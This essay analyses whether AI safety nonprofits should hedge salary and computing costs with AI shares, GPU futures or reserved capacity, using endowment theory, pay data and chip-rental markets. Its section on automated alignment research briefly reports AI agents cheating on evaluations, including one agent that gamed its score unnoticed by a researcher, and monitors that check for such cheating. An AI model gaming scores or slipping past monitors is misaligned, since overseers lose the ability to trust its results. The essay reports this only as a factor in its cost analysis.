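Constantinides's other objection concerns what a university is for. He imagines a small research university in a rural area with one dominant industry, which supplies its students, research contracts and endowment income. Under Merton's model, the university should branch out into other fields and, if possible, short the industry's shares. Constantinides suggests that society might be better off if the university instead specialized in the industry's needs and invested in its shares. If the industry flourished, the university would have the money to serve it. If the industry collapsed, the university would collapse too, but it would no longer have a purpose. He says there is "no simple answer" to which policy is better.

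He wants the university to have money when its work is most useful, an argument that is close to mission hedging and unrelated to rising costs. Merton's equation can include this too, because he notes that anything else that changes a university's need for money would add a similar hedging term. For a safety organization, one term could depend on how AI shares move with salaries, and another on how they move with the importance of safety work. Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2015), in *Why Are University Endowments Large and Risky?*, find that changes in how productive a university's own projects are strongly affect how large an endowment it should keep and how it should invest it.

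### How universities invest in practice

In *Background Risk and University Endowment Funds* (2012), Dimmock tested the part of Merton's model that concerns outside income by comparing the endowments of 605 American universities. Those with more volatile outside income invested more cautiously. An increase of one standard deviation in this volatility, a typical difference between universities, was associated with holding 4.3 percentage points more in bonds and other fixed-income assets and 3.2 points less in alternative assets, such as hedge funds and venture capital.

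This suggests that endowment managers do consider the rest of the university's finances. They might not have, because the economist James Tobin had argued in 1974 that trustees should ignore other income and concentrate on smooth payouts that treat each generation fairly.

Dimmock found no sign, however, that universities pay attention to whether their income rises and falls with the stock market, which determines the size of a shadow investment. He considers this result inconclusive because the correlations are hard to measure. His estimates average about zero, and half fall between −0.18 and 0.16. He had only about 19 yearly changes in income for each university, so chance alone would produce a spread of about this size even if every true correlation were zero. A young safety organization would have even less data for estimating its own correlations.

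The evidence about costs is slight. *Portfolio Choice, Background Risk, and University Endowment Funds* (Dimmock, 2010), an earlier draft of the paper, reported that research-intensive universities held significantly safer portfolios, and suggested that they were protecting themselves against swings in research funding. In the published version, the link between research spending and portfolio volatility is weak, and research spending has no significant effect on the choice between types of asset. Holding safer assets is also different from choosing an asset that rises with a particular cost.

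Rosen and Sappington (2015), in *What Do University Endowment Managers Worry About?*, followed 729 universities from 1987 to 2009, so they could see how each one responded as its finances changed. Universities held 7.5 percentage points more in alternative assets when their expected outside income rose by one standard deviation, and 1.1 points less when the variability of that income rose by a similar amount. The first result fits Merton's point that a university with more outside wealth can take more risk with its endowment. They also mention, but did not test, an "intriguing implication" of Merton's model, that Stanford might hold very few technology stocks, or even short them, because it receives so many gifts from Silicon Valley.

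In *Economic Budgeting for Endowment-Dependent Universities*, Campbell, Stein and Wu (2024) estimated the value of a university's future income and costs, the kind of calculation Merton's first two steps require. They found that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences would need $28.4 billion in today's money to cover its future spending beyond what tuition, research funding and other revenue would pay for. The faculty had $17.7 billion and could expect future gifts worth $4.2 billion, which left it $6.5 billion short. They counted only gifts that relieve the existing budget, because a gift for a new research centre also brings new costs. A safety organization that followed Merton's procedure would have to leave out grants for new projects for the same reason.

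Such estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. When Campbell and colleagues lowered the assumed return on the endowment from 7 to 6 percent, the shortfall doubled to $13.2 billion. Merton's $200 million of other income would be just as hard to estimate.

In the Harvard calculation, staff costs also have a large effect on the shortfall, which would shrink by $2.2 billion if compensation grew half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2028. By comparison, a 15 percent fall in the endowment's value in one bad year would add about $2.7 billion to the shortfall. But the calculation assumes that pay grows at a steady rate, so it doesn't show which assets might hedge an unexpected change in pay. Campbell and colleagues recommend flexible spending instead, and say that a university should take only as much investment risk as its ability to adjust its spending allows.

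Schoar, in *Comment on Paper Economic Budgeting for Endowment-Dependent Universities*, replies that some costs can't shrink when returns are poor, and that a university should discount these at a lower rate, which raises their present value. She also describes research by Jeffrey Brown and colleagues, who found that universities cut endowment payouts by 8.2 percent in a year when the endowment lost 10 percent. The number of support staff fell by 5.1 percent and the number of tenure-track faculty by nearly 5 percent, while administrators largely kept their jobs.

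## A safety group's payroll when AI companies compete for staff

Merton expected biologists to cost more to hire when biotech companies prospered. AI companies have far more money to compete for researchers. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Safety nonprofits can't match that, but whether they should hedge depends on how much and how soon their own salaries rise when AI companies do well.

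Job notices and tax filings provide some pay data for MIRI and four other AI safety groups. METR measures what AI systems can do without human help and how dangerous those abilities could become. Redwood Research studies the risk of AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. FAR.AI tests AI models for weaknesses, and Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models secretly pursue their own goals.

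### How much of the budget is pay

According to MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), salaries made up two-thirds of its spending in 2024, or about 76 percent with benefits and payroll taxes included. Salaries made up half of METR's $8.2 million in spending that year, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of METR's tax filing. A 10 percent rise in salaries would have added 6.6 percent to MIRI's spending and 5 percent to METR's.

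The number of staff affected Redwood's payroll much more than what each of them earned. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows total salaries falling from $5.1 million in 2022 to $0.7 million in 2024, although the pay of its two lead researchers hardly changed. Five members of its technical staff left between June 2023 and July 2024. Part of the fall probably also reflects a change in who employed the staff of Constellation, a research centre that Redwood used to run. A treasurer who bought AI shares in 2022 to hedge Redwood's payroll would have made large gains while the payroll fell by 85 percent.

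### What safety groups and AI companies offer

In an old notice that was still online in June 2026, METR (2026) promised pay "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)". It now promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page.

The table compares advertised salaries. METR's figures come from its own job notices and from a copy of its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* notice. The others come from 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*, FAR.AI's *Research Scientist*, Apollo Research's *Research Scientist or Engineer*, and Accel's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a copy of a notice from the AI company Anthropic.

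| Employer | Role | Date | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Research engineer | By May 2024 | $180,000–420,000 |
| METR | Senior research engineer or scientist | December 2025 | $250,000–450,000 |
| METR | Member of technical staff | June 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| Redwood Research | Researcher | November 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
| FAR.AI | Research scientist | April 2026 | $120,000–190,000 |
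| Apollo Research | Research scientist or engineer | 2025 | £100,000–200,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | April 2026 | $350,000–500,000, plus stock |

The bottom of METR's range rose by 59 percent in about two years and the top by 20 percent. However, the roles aren't identical, and advertised ranges are erratic. A May 2026 copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists $258,000 to $341,000 for what seems to be the same job. The ranges can also be far from what people earn. Nobody on METR's 2024 tax filing had a salary above $270,000, even counting pay from related organizations.

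Redwood Research has raised its pay. Its range for researchers now starts at $350,000, which is more than its chief scientist earned in 2024. It offers $200,000 to $300,000 for operations jobs, whereas in an early notice it gave a typical range of $100,000 to $170,000.

FAR.AI's salaries rose much less. When it had 12 staff, it offered research engineers $80,000 to $175,000 in *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*. A December 2025 copy of its *Research Engineer* notice listed the same range, and a January 2026 version listed $100,000 to $190,000. Apollo's range was the same in 2026 as in 2025, although a listing on the Effective Altruism website now adds equity. Pay has therefore risen by very different amounts at groups in the same field during the same AI boom, and a hedge ratio that suited Redwood would be far too high for FAR.AI.

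### Pay rises and share prices, 2022 to 2024

Tax filings are better evidence than job notices because they record actual pay. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists four people in every year from 2021 to 2024. The table compares their median pay rise with the share price of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share price | −50% | +239% | +171% |
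| Median pay rise for four people at MIRI | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| Pay changes for Redwood's two lead researchers | (no full-year figure for 2021) | −1% and +8% | 0% and 0% |

MIRI gave its largest raises in the year AI shares slumped. It could afford them because it had received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, more than three times the 2020 total. A one-year delay between share prices and pay wouldn't explain the pattern either, because the smallest raises came in 2024, just after Nvidia's best year of the three.

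Six people are a tiny sample, and some changed jobs. One of the four at MIRI, for example, became chief executive and later received a 61 percent raise. But the filings don't support the idea that safety groups' pay follows AI shares within a year. The much higher salaries that Redwood advertised in 2026 fit a slower link, in which an organization leaves its pay unchanged for years and then raises it all at once. Such a raise might happen once during the life of a five-year endowment, or not at all.

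### The part of lab pay that follows share prices

Anthropic has advertised one research role at $315,000 to $340,000 and another at $340,000 to $425,000, both with stock in addition to salary. The stock's value depends on the company's share price, so an employee's total pay can change a lot even if her salary doesn't.

Suppose an AI company pays a researcher a salary of $400,000 and grants her shares worth $1.6 million. She receives a quarter of the shares each year for four years, as long as she stays.

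| Share price after the grant | Salary | Value of shares received each year | Total yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Stays the same | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Doubles | $400,000 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |

If the share price doubles, a nonprofit that wants to hire her has to persuade her to give up $1.2 million a year. A new graduate may be no harder to hire than before. If the company still offers new recruits $1.6 million in shares, they get half as many shares and their expected pay stays at $800,000. A rise in the share price therefore makes experienced lab staff more expensive to hire immediately, but affects new recruits only if the company raises the value of its offers. A private company's share price changes only when investors buy in or employees sell, so it may also lag behind the listed AI shares that a nonprofit could hold.

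METR's promise covers base salaries, which are the same in all three rows. If nonprofits compete with labs on salary but don't try to match the stock, their budgets don't include the most volatile part of lab pay, though it still affects who is willing to work for them.

### How an outside offer reaches a nonprofit's budget

AI companies also hire staff away from one another. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes rivals trying to keep their researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements. A nonprofit whose researcher receives an outside offer can raise her pay, replace her, or manage without her, and each choice affects its costs differently.

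A raise for one employee may have to go to others too. If a nonprofit raises one employee's salary from $300,000 to $360,000 and has to give nine colleagues at the same level the same raise, payroll rises by $600,000 a year instead of $60,000. This is one reason pay might stay flat for years and then jump.

A replacement may cost more than the person who left, and finding one takes time and money. METR has offered a $21,000 bonus for referring a successful candidate, and FAR.AI gives applicants a paid trial of one to two weeks.

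If the nonprofit leaves the post empty, its payroll falls by $300,000. According to *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries*, a machine-written summary from 0dev, METR has 35 staff and can't recruit enough qualified researchers. An organization in that position may already have money it can't spend on research. Gains on AI shares would help it only if higher salaries would fill the posts.

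Funders may also absorb part of the increase. Manifund, a nonprofit that funds AI safety projects, complains in notes for a talk that grants are "budgeted to cost, not value" (Manifund, 2025). Under that practice, an organization can include higher salaries in its next application. If its funder agrees to pay them, the organization has to cover the increase only until the grant is renewed.

### What holds nonprofit pay down

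Some researchers accept much less money to work on safety outside an AI company. The highest pay FAR.AI advertised for a research scientist is $160,000 below the lowest Anthropic advertised for an alignment researcher, yet FAR.AI grew from 12 staff to more than 30. It also hires remotely in most countries, so some of its staff don't pay Bay Area rents.

Higher pay at AI labs may even leave nonprofits with the most committed researchers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new employees come for the pay and not the mission. People who choose a job for its pay were unlikely to join a nonprofit anyway, so a safety group may not lose anyone when labs offer them more.

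A rise in share prices can also make some people cheaper to hire. A researcher who has sold $5 million of company stock can take a job at $200,000 without worrying about her mortgage, and the more the shares rise, the more people can do the same. But the shares she has yet to receive also become more valuable, which gives her a reason to stay at the company until she has them. A boom might therefore make lab staff harder to hire at first and easier a few years later.

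The supply of new researchers is growing too. According to Manifund, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, has granted $60 million to MATS and $25 million to BlueDot, which train people to enter the field. Their graduates compete mainly for junior jobs, so they do less to hold down the pay of experienced researchers. Demand is also high. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them".

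Salaries seldom fall when share prices do, so a raise can last much longer than the gain that paid for it. Suppose AI shares rise by 40 percent, and the imaginary organization with a $7 million payroll has to raise salaries by 5 percent more than it planned, which costs $350,000 a year. If it held $875,000 of AI equity before the rise, the gain covers the first year of that cost. If the shares then fall by 40 percent and the organization still holds them all, they are worth $735,000, less than at the start, and it still has to pay the extra $350,000 every year.

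To cover the raise for five years, the organization would have needed about $4.4 million of shares and would have had to sell them before they fell. If the shares fell by 40 percent before it sold them, it would lose $1.75 million. It would save that much over the five years only if its raises then came in 5 percent below plan and pay didn't catch up later.

### What it would take to measure the link

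These filings and notices are too sparse to estimate the correlation between safety researchers' pay and AI share prices. An estimate would require yearly salaries for the same role and level at several organizations, including offers that candidates turned down, and the value of the stock that AI companies grant to comparable staff. Total payroll is a poor substitute for the salary data, as Redwood's figures show. Analysts could then compare changes in nonprofit pay with share prices in the same year and in each of the previous two or three years.

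Safety groups could pool this information without naming anyone, but collecting enough of it would still take years. With only ten yearly observations, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. More organizations would help less than more years, because all organizations face the same share prices in any given year.

An organization can calculate what a hedge would be worth under different assumptions. Suppose unexpected changes in pay have a volatility of 10 percent a year and AI equity has a volatility of 40 percent. Without a hedge, a $7 million payroll would typically differ from its budget by $700,000.

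| Correlation | AI equity that leaves the least uncertainty | Typical gap with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $700,000 |
| 0.3 | $525,000 | $668,000 |
| 0.6 | $1,050,000 | $560,000 |

The record from 2022 to 2024 gives little reason to assume a one-year correlation even as high as 0.3. Even at 0.3, the best hedge would reduce the typical gap by only $32,000, about a tenth of an experienced researcher's salary.

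### When AI agents do some of the research

The cost in Merton's model is the cost of a unit of research. AI progress could lower that cost even while it raises salaries, by letting AI agents do some of the work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Their agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

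1. Several agents survey earlier research on one kind of misbehaviour. Five others then work on it in parallel.
2. Each of the five proposes a way to train the model and writes it up before seeing any results. An AI monitor checks the code for cheating, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety tests and disqualifies any method that makes it significantly worse at general tasks.
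5. The agents see one another's scores and code and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The best method for each kind of misbehaviour closed part of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten kinds, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

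For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it overstates how well they would do if they had to repeat it.

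An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents also need 75 GPU-hours for 150 half-hour training runs (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip), and monitoring and testing cost extra.

If agents can replace many hours of human work, the cost of research could fall in an AI boom. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $15,000. A boom then raises her pay by 30 percent, to $195 an hour, but agents can now do half of the work at $4 an hour, with each agent hour replacing one of hers. The project now costs $9,950, about a third less than before. At those rates, it costs less than it did before the boom if agents take over more than about 24 percent of the hours.

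If research becomes cheaper when AI shares gain, the correlation in Merton's formula is negative, and the case for the hedge could reverse. An organization that wants steady output should then hold less AI stock than it would for the return alone, because it will need more money if AI disappoints and people still have to do the work.

How far this applies depends on the kind of research. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests could score, and expect humans to keep choosing the tests and refining the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage the work. Checking the agents also takes skilled people. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment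 team at Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which one agent spent some of its time gaming the score and a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice.

If experiments become cheap to run but stay expensive to check, the people who can judge the results become more valuable, and their pay could rise faster than before. A group like METR, which has to produce trustworthy assessments of AI systems, might save little on staff. A group that mostly runs experiments on small models could save a lot on staff but would spend more on model fees and chips.

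## The compute bill and the futures meant to hedge it

The imaginary organization spends only $1 million of its $10 million budget on computing, but the price of computing can change much faster than pay. In the year to November 2026, the rent for an H100, an AI chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, rose nearly 60 percent. If the organization did all its computing on rented H100s and used as many hours as before, its compute bill would grow by about $600,000, the same as the cost of an unplanned 8.6 percent pay rise for the whole staff.

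An organization can often agree today on the price of computing it will use later, though it can't buy its researchers' future work at today's salaries. As a hedge against computing costs, AI equity therefore has to be compared with reserving capacity, owning chips, and using a futures market that the exchange operator CME Group has been trying to open.

### Three costs of computing

An organization may care about the price of a GPU-hour, the cost of completing a particular task, or the cost of experiments that keep pace with the largest AI models. Rents affect all three, but the cost of a piece of work also depends on how much computing it takes:

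cost of the work = GPU-hours needed × rent per GPU-hour

Rapid AI progress can raise chip rents, because more companies want chips. It can also make a given task cheaper, because researchers find ways to do it with less computing. But the leading companies also train larger models, so a group that wants to study similar systems needs more GPU-hours. In the table, a hypothetical boom raises rents by 30 percent, and three organizations each spent $1 million on computing the year before.

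| What the organization wants | GPU-hours needed | Cost after the boom |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of GPU-hours | No change | $1.3 million |
| The same tasks | 60% fewer | $520,000 |
| Experiments that keep pace with the largest models | Three times as many | $3.9 million |

In a boom like this one, an organization that repeats the same tasks doesn't need a hedge, because its compute bill falls by almost half. One that tries to keep pace faces a much larger bill, mostly because it uses more GPU-hours. A contract that fixed the GPU rental price would save it $900,000 but still leave it with a bill of $3 million. A custom "AI progress swap", which would pay out when AI advances quickly, would better hedge the cost of the extra GPU-hours.

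Newer chips also make the hourly price a poor guide to the cost of a task. In the week to 28 November 2026, an H100 cost $2.95 an hour and a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, cost $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 is cheaper only for jobs it finishes at least 3.2 times as fast. Neither price matters much for small experiments. For example, the 75 GPU-hours that five AI agents needed to work on one kind of misbehaviour would cost about $220 on H100s.

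Many organizations use AI models through a company's service instead of renting chips. They pay per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In November 2026, the average price of a token fell 39 percent from October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Customers used 79 percent more tokens, so their spending still rose 8 percent. In the same month, chip rents at providers outside the largest cloud companies rose 6.7 percent for the H100 and 10.9 percent for the B200.

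This average can fall even if no company cuts its prices. For example, suppose a strong model costs $10 per million tokens and a weak one costs $1. In October, customers buy 50 million tokens from each and pay an average of $5.50 per million. In November, they buy 50 million from the strong model again, but 129 million from the weak one. They use 79 percent more tokens and spend 14 percent more, while the average price falls by 36 percent. These changes are close to the real figures.

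EconoTimes attributes the fall to sharper price competition, but it also mentions heavier use of Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. "Flash" usually marks a smaller, cheaper model, so a safety group that has to test the strongest models may have saved nothing.

### Rents and Nvidia's share price

Silicon Data, a company that tracks the market for AI chips, has published an index of H100 rents since September 2024. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), puts the index at about $3.11 an hour in late November 2026, after a rise of nearly 60 percent in a year. That implies a rent of about $1.95 a year earlier. The index started above $3.11, so rents must have fallen by more than a third before they rose again.

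| Period | H100 rent | Nvidia's share price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to November 2025 | Fell by more than a third, to about $1.95 | Rose by roughly half |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | Rose by nearly 60%, to about $3.11 | Fell by more than 30% |

In both periods, compute rental prices and Nvidia's share price moved in opposite directions. An organization that held the shares as a hedge would have made money in the first period, when its computing got cheaper, and lost money in the second, when it got more expensive.

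The result for the second period depends heavily on the date of sale. Nvidia's shares peaked in October 2026 and then lost nearly half their value, which implies that at the peak they were about a third higher than a year before. Suppose an organization had bought $500,000 of the shares in November 2025 to hedge a $1 million compute bill. Selling at the peak would have made it about $160,000, roughly a quarter of the extra $600,000 it was about to need. If it had still held the shares in late November 2026, it would have lost at least $150,000 and been $750,000 short.

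The shares moved partly for reasons that had little to do with the price of computing. Nvidia announced on 12 November that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was resigning. By 20 November its shares were more than 29 percent below their level at the end of October, despite strong quarterly results. A broader holding would have lost less from one company's troubles. On the worst day, Nvidia fell by 14 percent, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by a little over 5 percent.

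Two periods are far too few to estimate a correlation. The index's whole history gives only about 26 monthly changes, so a correlation, positive or negative, would have to be stronger than about 0.39 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Even a clear result might not last, because a few large events have driven both prices since 2024.

### When there are more chips to rent

Changes in demand for AI move chip rental prices and chipmakers' shares in the same direction, but changes in the supply of chips often don't. Nvidia sells chips, many of them to companies that rent them out. A year of record sales is good for Nvidia's shares, but it also leaves those companies with more chips to rent out, which probably helped lower rental prices before 2026.

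| Event | GPU rents | Chipmakers' shares | Effect on a hedge of chipmakers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies want more AI than expected | Rise | Rise | Gains when the bill grows |
| Chipmakers sell more chips than renters need | Fall | Often rise at first | Gains when the bill shrinks |
| A chip factory stops work | Rise | Fall | Loses when the bill grows |
| Lenders stop financing chip purchases | May rise, as buyers rent instead | Fall | May lose when the bill grows |
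| A government restricts exports | Fall at home | Fall | Loses when the bill shrinks |

The shares work as a hedge after a surge in demand or a new export restriction. A factory shutdown does the most harm, because the organization has to pay more to rent compute just after losing part of its reserves.

All of this may have been happening in late 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had raised prices for its older ones by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter. The finance website ZeroHedge suggested that H100 rents had risen partly because lenders were lending less against chips, so companies that would have bought them had to rent.

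Then, at the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the same reporting, adds that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. It attributes the fall to new American export controls, which left more chips in the United States, and to higher financing costs and delays in building data centres. Tight credit has therefore been used to explain both the rise and the fall. It could have caused both if it pushed some companies to rent existing chips and others to postpone long commitments.

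Parekh (2026) also mentions in *AI* that Anthropic had returned some of its chips. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said rents for the large clusters that companies use to train models were still rising.

Lower chip rents can eventually hurt chipmakers too, because companies that earn less from renting out each chip order fewer chips. The bank Mizuho estimated that a fall of 4 to 13 percent in Nvidia's selling prices could reduce its earnings per share by 6 to 18 percent in the 2029 financial year. Rents and Nvidia's share price therefore tend to move together somewhat. But investors try to anticipate such falls, so the shares can drop long before an organization's own rent does.

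Shares in a company that rents out chips might follow chip rents more closely than Nvidia's shares do. CoreWeave, for example, earns more when it can charge more for chips it already owns. But it has rented out many of its chips on multi-year contracts, so higher rents raise its income only gradually. Companies like this also depend on borrowed money, so their shares could fall in a credit squeeze even while rents were rising.

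### One futures contract, step by step

A futures contract on GPU rents depends much less than AI stock does on what investors think of AI companies. CME planned two such contracts, one for the H100 and one for the B200. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running nonstop for a month. The contracts settle in cash against Silicon Data's index, so an organization still rents its chips in the usual way.

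Suppose the organization expects to need 7,300 H100-hours in March, or about ten chips running all month, and the March contract trades at $3.00 per GPU-hour.

1. The organization buys ten contracts and budgets 7,300 × $3.00 = $21,900. It also gives its broker a deposit.
2. Each time the March price moves by one cent, the organization gains or loses $7.30 per contract. The exchange settles these gains and losses in cash every day.
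3. By the end of March, rents have risen to $3.60. The organization pays its provider $26,280 and has gained 60 cents × 7,300 = $4,380 on the contracts. Its net cost is $21,900.
4. If rents had instead fallen to $2.40, it would have paid its provider $17,520 and lost $4,380 on the contracts. Its net cost would again be $21,900.

An organization that isn't a member of the exchange would pay CME's listed fees of $6.85 per contract, or $68.50 for all ten, plus its broker's fee.

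The organization has locked in the futures price, which may differ from today's rent. If traders already expected rents to reach $3.60 by March, the futures price would be about $3.60, and the hedge would protect only against a rise above that.

The contracts are small enough for a nonprofit to use. At $3.00 an hour, a $1 million budget buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, which would take 456 contracts to cover over a year, or 38 a month. The exchange's fees would be about $3,100. CME planned to list contracts for each of the next 36 months, though the distant ones may attract few traders.

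The daily cash payments are a bigger obstacle. If the organization bought contracts for the whole year and their prices fell from $3.00 to $2.00, it would owe about $333,000 almost at once. It would save the same amount on compute rental, but only month by month. British pension funds had the same problem in 2022. An organization that hedges with futures therefore needs spare cash, or it may have to close the hedge at a loss.

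### Whose rent the index measures

The worked example assumes that the organization's rent moves exactly with the index. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that the indexes track on-demand prices, while actual rents vary with the chip, location and contract terms. If the organization's provider had raised its rent by $1.00 when the index rose by 60 cents, the organization would have paid $7,300 more in rent and received only $4,380 from the futures.

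Measures of the rent for the same chip can differ widely. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). This 79-cent gap would harm a hedge only if it widened or narrowed, because the contract pays for changes in the index. In November, measures of B200 rents moved in opposite directions. EconoTimes reported a 10.9 percent rise over the month, but the rental platform Ornn recorded an 8.8 percent fall in on-demand prices between 8 and 24 November.

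How well the futures hedge an organization's costs also depends on which chip it rents. In the week to 28 November, rents rose by 2.1 percent for the H100 and 14.7 percent for the H200, an upgraded version for which CME planned no contract. The B200 rose by 4.7 percent, while the B300, its more expensive successor, fell by 5.7 percent. The futures would be an even worse hedge for an organization that pays for tokens, since the average price of a token fell in a month when H100 rents rose.

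Even an imperfect futures contract would probably be a better hedge than AI stock for an organization that rents H100s or B200s by the hour. If rents have a volatility of 40 percent a year, a $1 million compute bill will typically differ from its budget by $400,000. A hedge with a 0.9 correlation with rents would reduce that to about $174,000. AI stock with a 0.3 correlation would reduce it only to $382,000, and there is no reason in the record since 2024 to expect even 0.3.

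### The regulator's review

CME Group (2026) announced the contracts on 11 August and planned to launch them on 5 October if regulators didn't object. Also in August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, asked the public what an exchange should consider before listing such contracts. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the request proposed no new rules.

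The CFTC was mainly concerned about how the market sets rental prices for compute. According to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a report on the delay by the Chinese financial site 金融界, companies negotiate many of these prices privately, so an index may not represent the whole market, and a large provider or customer might be able to influence it. SpaceX's November price cut of between a fifth and a third shows how much one provider's decision can change prices.

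On 21 September, the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, called the extra scrutiny normal for a new market. But CME's Terry Duffy questioned the long review, given that Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*).

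*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC received more than 100 responses. One came from the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group that wants exchanges to offer contracts on token prices as well as rents. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) summarizes the group's argument that the market has natural participants on both sides. Data-centre owners and their lenders lose when rents fall, and AI developers lose when computing becomes more expensive, so each side could take on the risk the other wants to shed. A contract on token prices would suit a safety group that mostly pays model fees, if it tracked the models the group uses rather than an average that shifts toward cheaper ones.

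Before relying on CME's contracts, an organization would need to confirm with the exchange that they had begun trading after the review, and find out how many people trade them. When few people trade a contract, a buyer may have to pay well above the expected rent and may struggle to sell it if plans change.

### Reservations, prepayment, owned chips and credits

An organization can also agree on a price directly with a provider, or avoid renting altogether. The table compares these options with futures and AI equity.

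| Option | Basis risk | Cash demands | Minimum size | Obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI equity | High | The purchase price, at the start | One share | None for the hedge itself |
| Futures | Moderate | A deposit, then daily payments if prices fall | One chip for one month | Low if newer chips have their own contracts |
| Multi-year reservation | None for the reserved chips | Fixed payments until the contract ends | Set by the provider | High on long contracts |
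| Prepayment at a fixed price | None, unless the provider fails | The whole sum, at the start | Set by the provider | Grows with the period covered |
| Owned chips | None for work that suits them | The purchase, then power, space and repairs | Often a server of eight chips | The owner bears all of it |
| Donated credits | None if in GPU-hours, high if in dollars | None | Set by the donor | Low if they expire soon |

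A reservation fixes the rent for the chips the organization will use, so it removes the basis risk that futures leave. But it also obliges the organization to pay for compute it had only planned to rent. Suppose the organization had reserved ten B200s for three years at $8 an hour each, or about $700,000 a year, just before rents on such contracts fell by 30 percent. It would be paying $210,000 a year more than someone who signed the same contract after the fall. Its bill would still match its budget, so the hedge would have worked in that sense.

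The organization would be in serious trouble only if it no longer wanted the chips. It could try to sublet them, but it would have to accept the new, lower rent and cover the difference. It might also have to compete with other companies for tenants. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggests that some companies had committed to more than they could use. A slump that lowers rents may also reduce grants from donors who own AI shares, leaving the organization with less income and a fixed compute bill. It would be safer to reserve only the chips needed for work it would do on any plausible budget, and rent the rest by the hour.

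Waiting can also save money. In late 2026, Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, obtained three-to-five-year leases on B200s and B300s for 20 percent less than the average rent in October. An organization whose experiments aren't urgent can postpone some of them when rents jump, losing only time.

Prepayment protects against higher rents if it buys a set number of GPU-hours. If the organization pays $1 million in January for computing that it uses evenly over the year, the provider holds its money for six months on average. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the organization loses about $20,000 in interest, so it should ask for a discount of at least 2 percent. It should ask for more if the provider is deep in debt, because customers who have paid in advance may get little back when a company fails.

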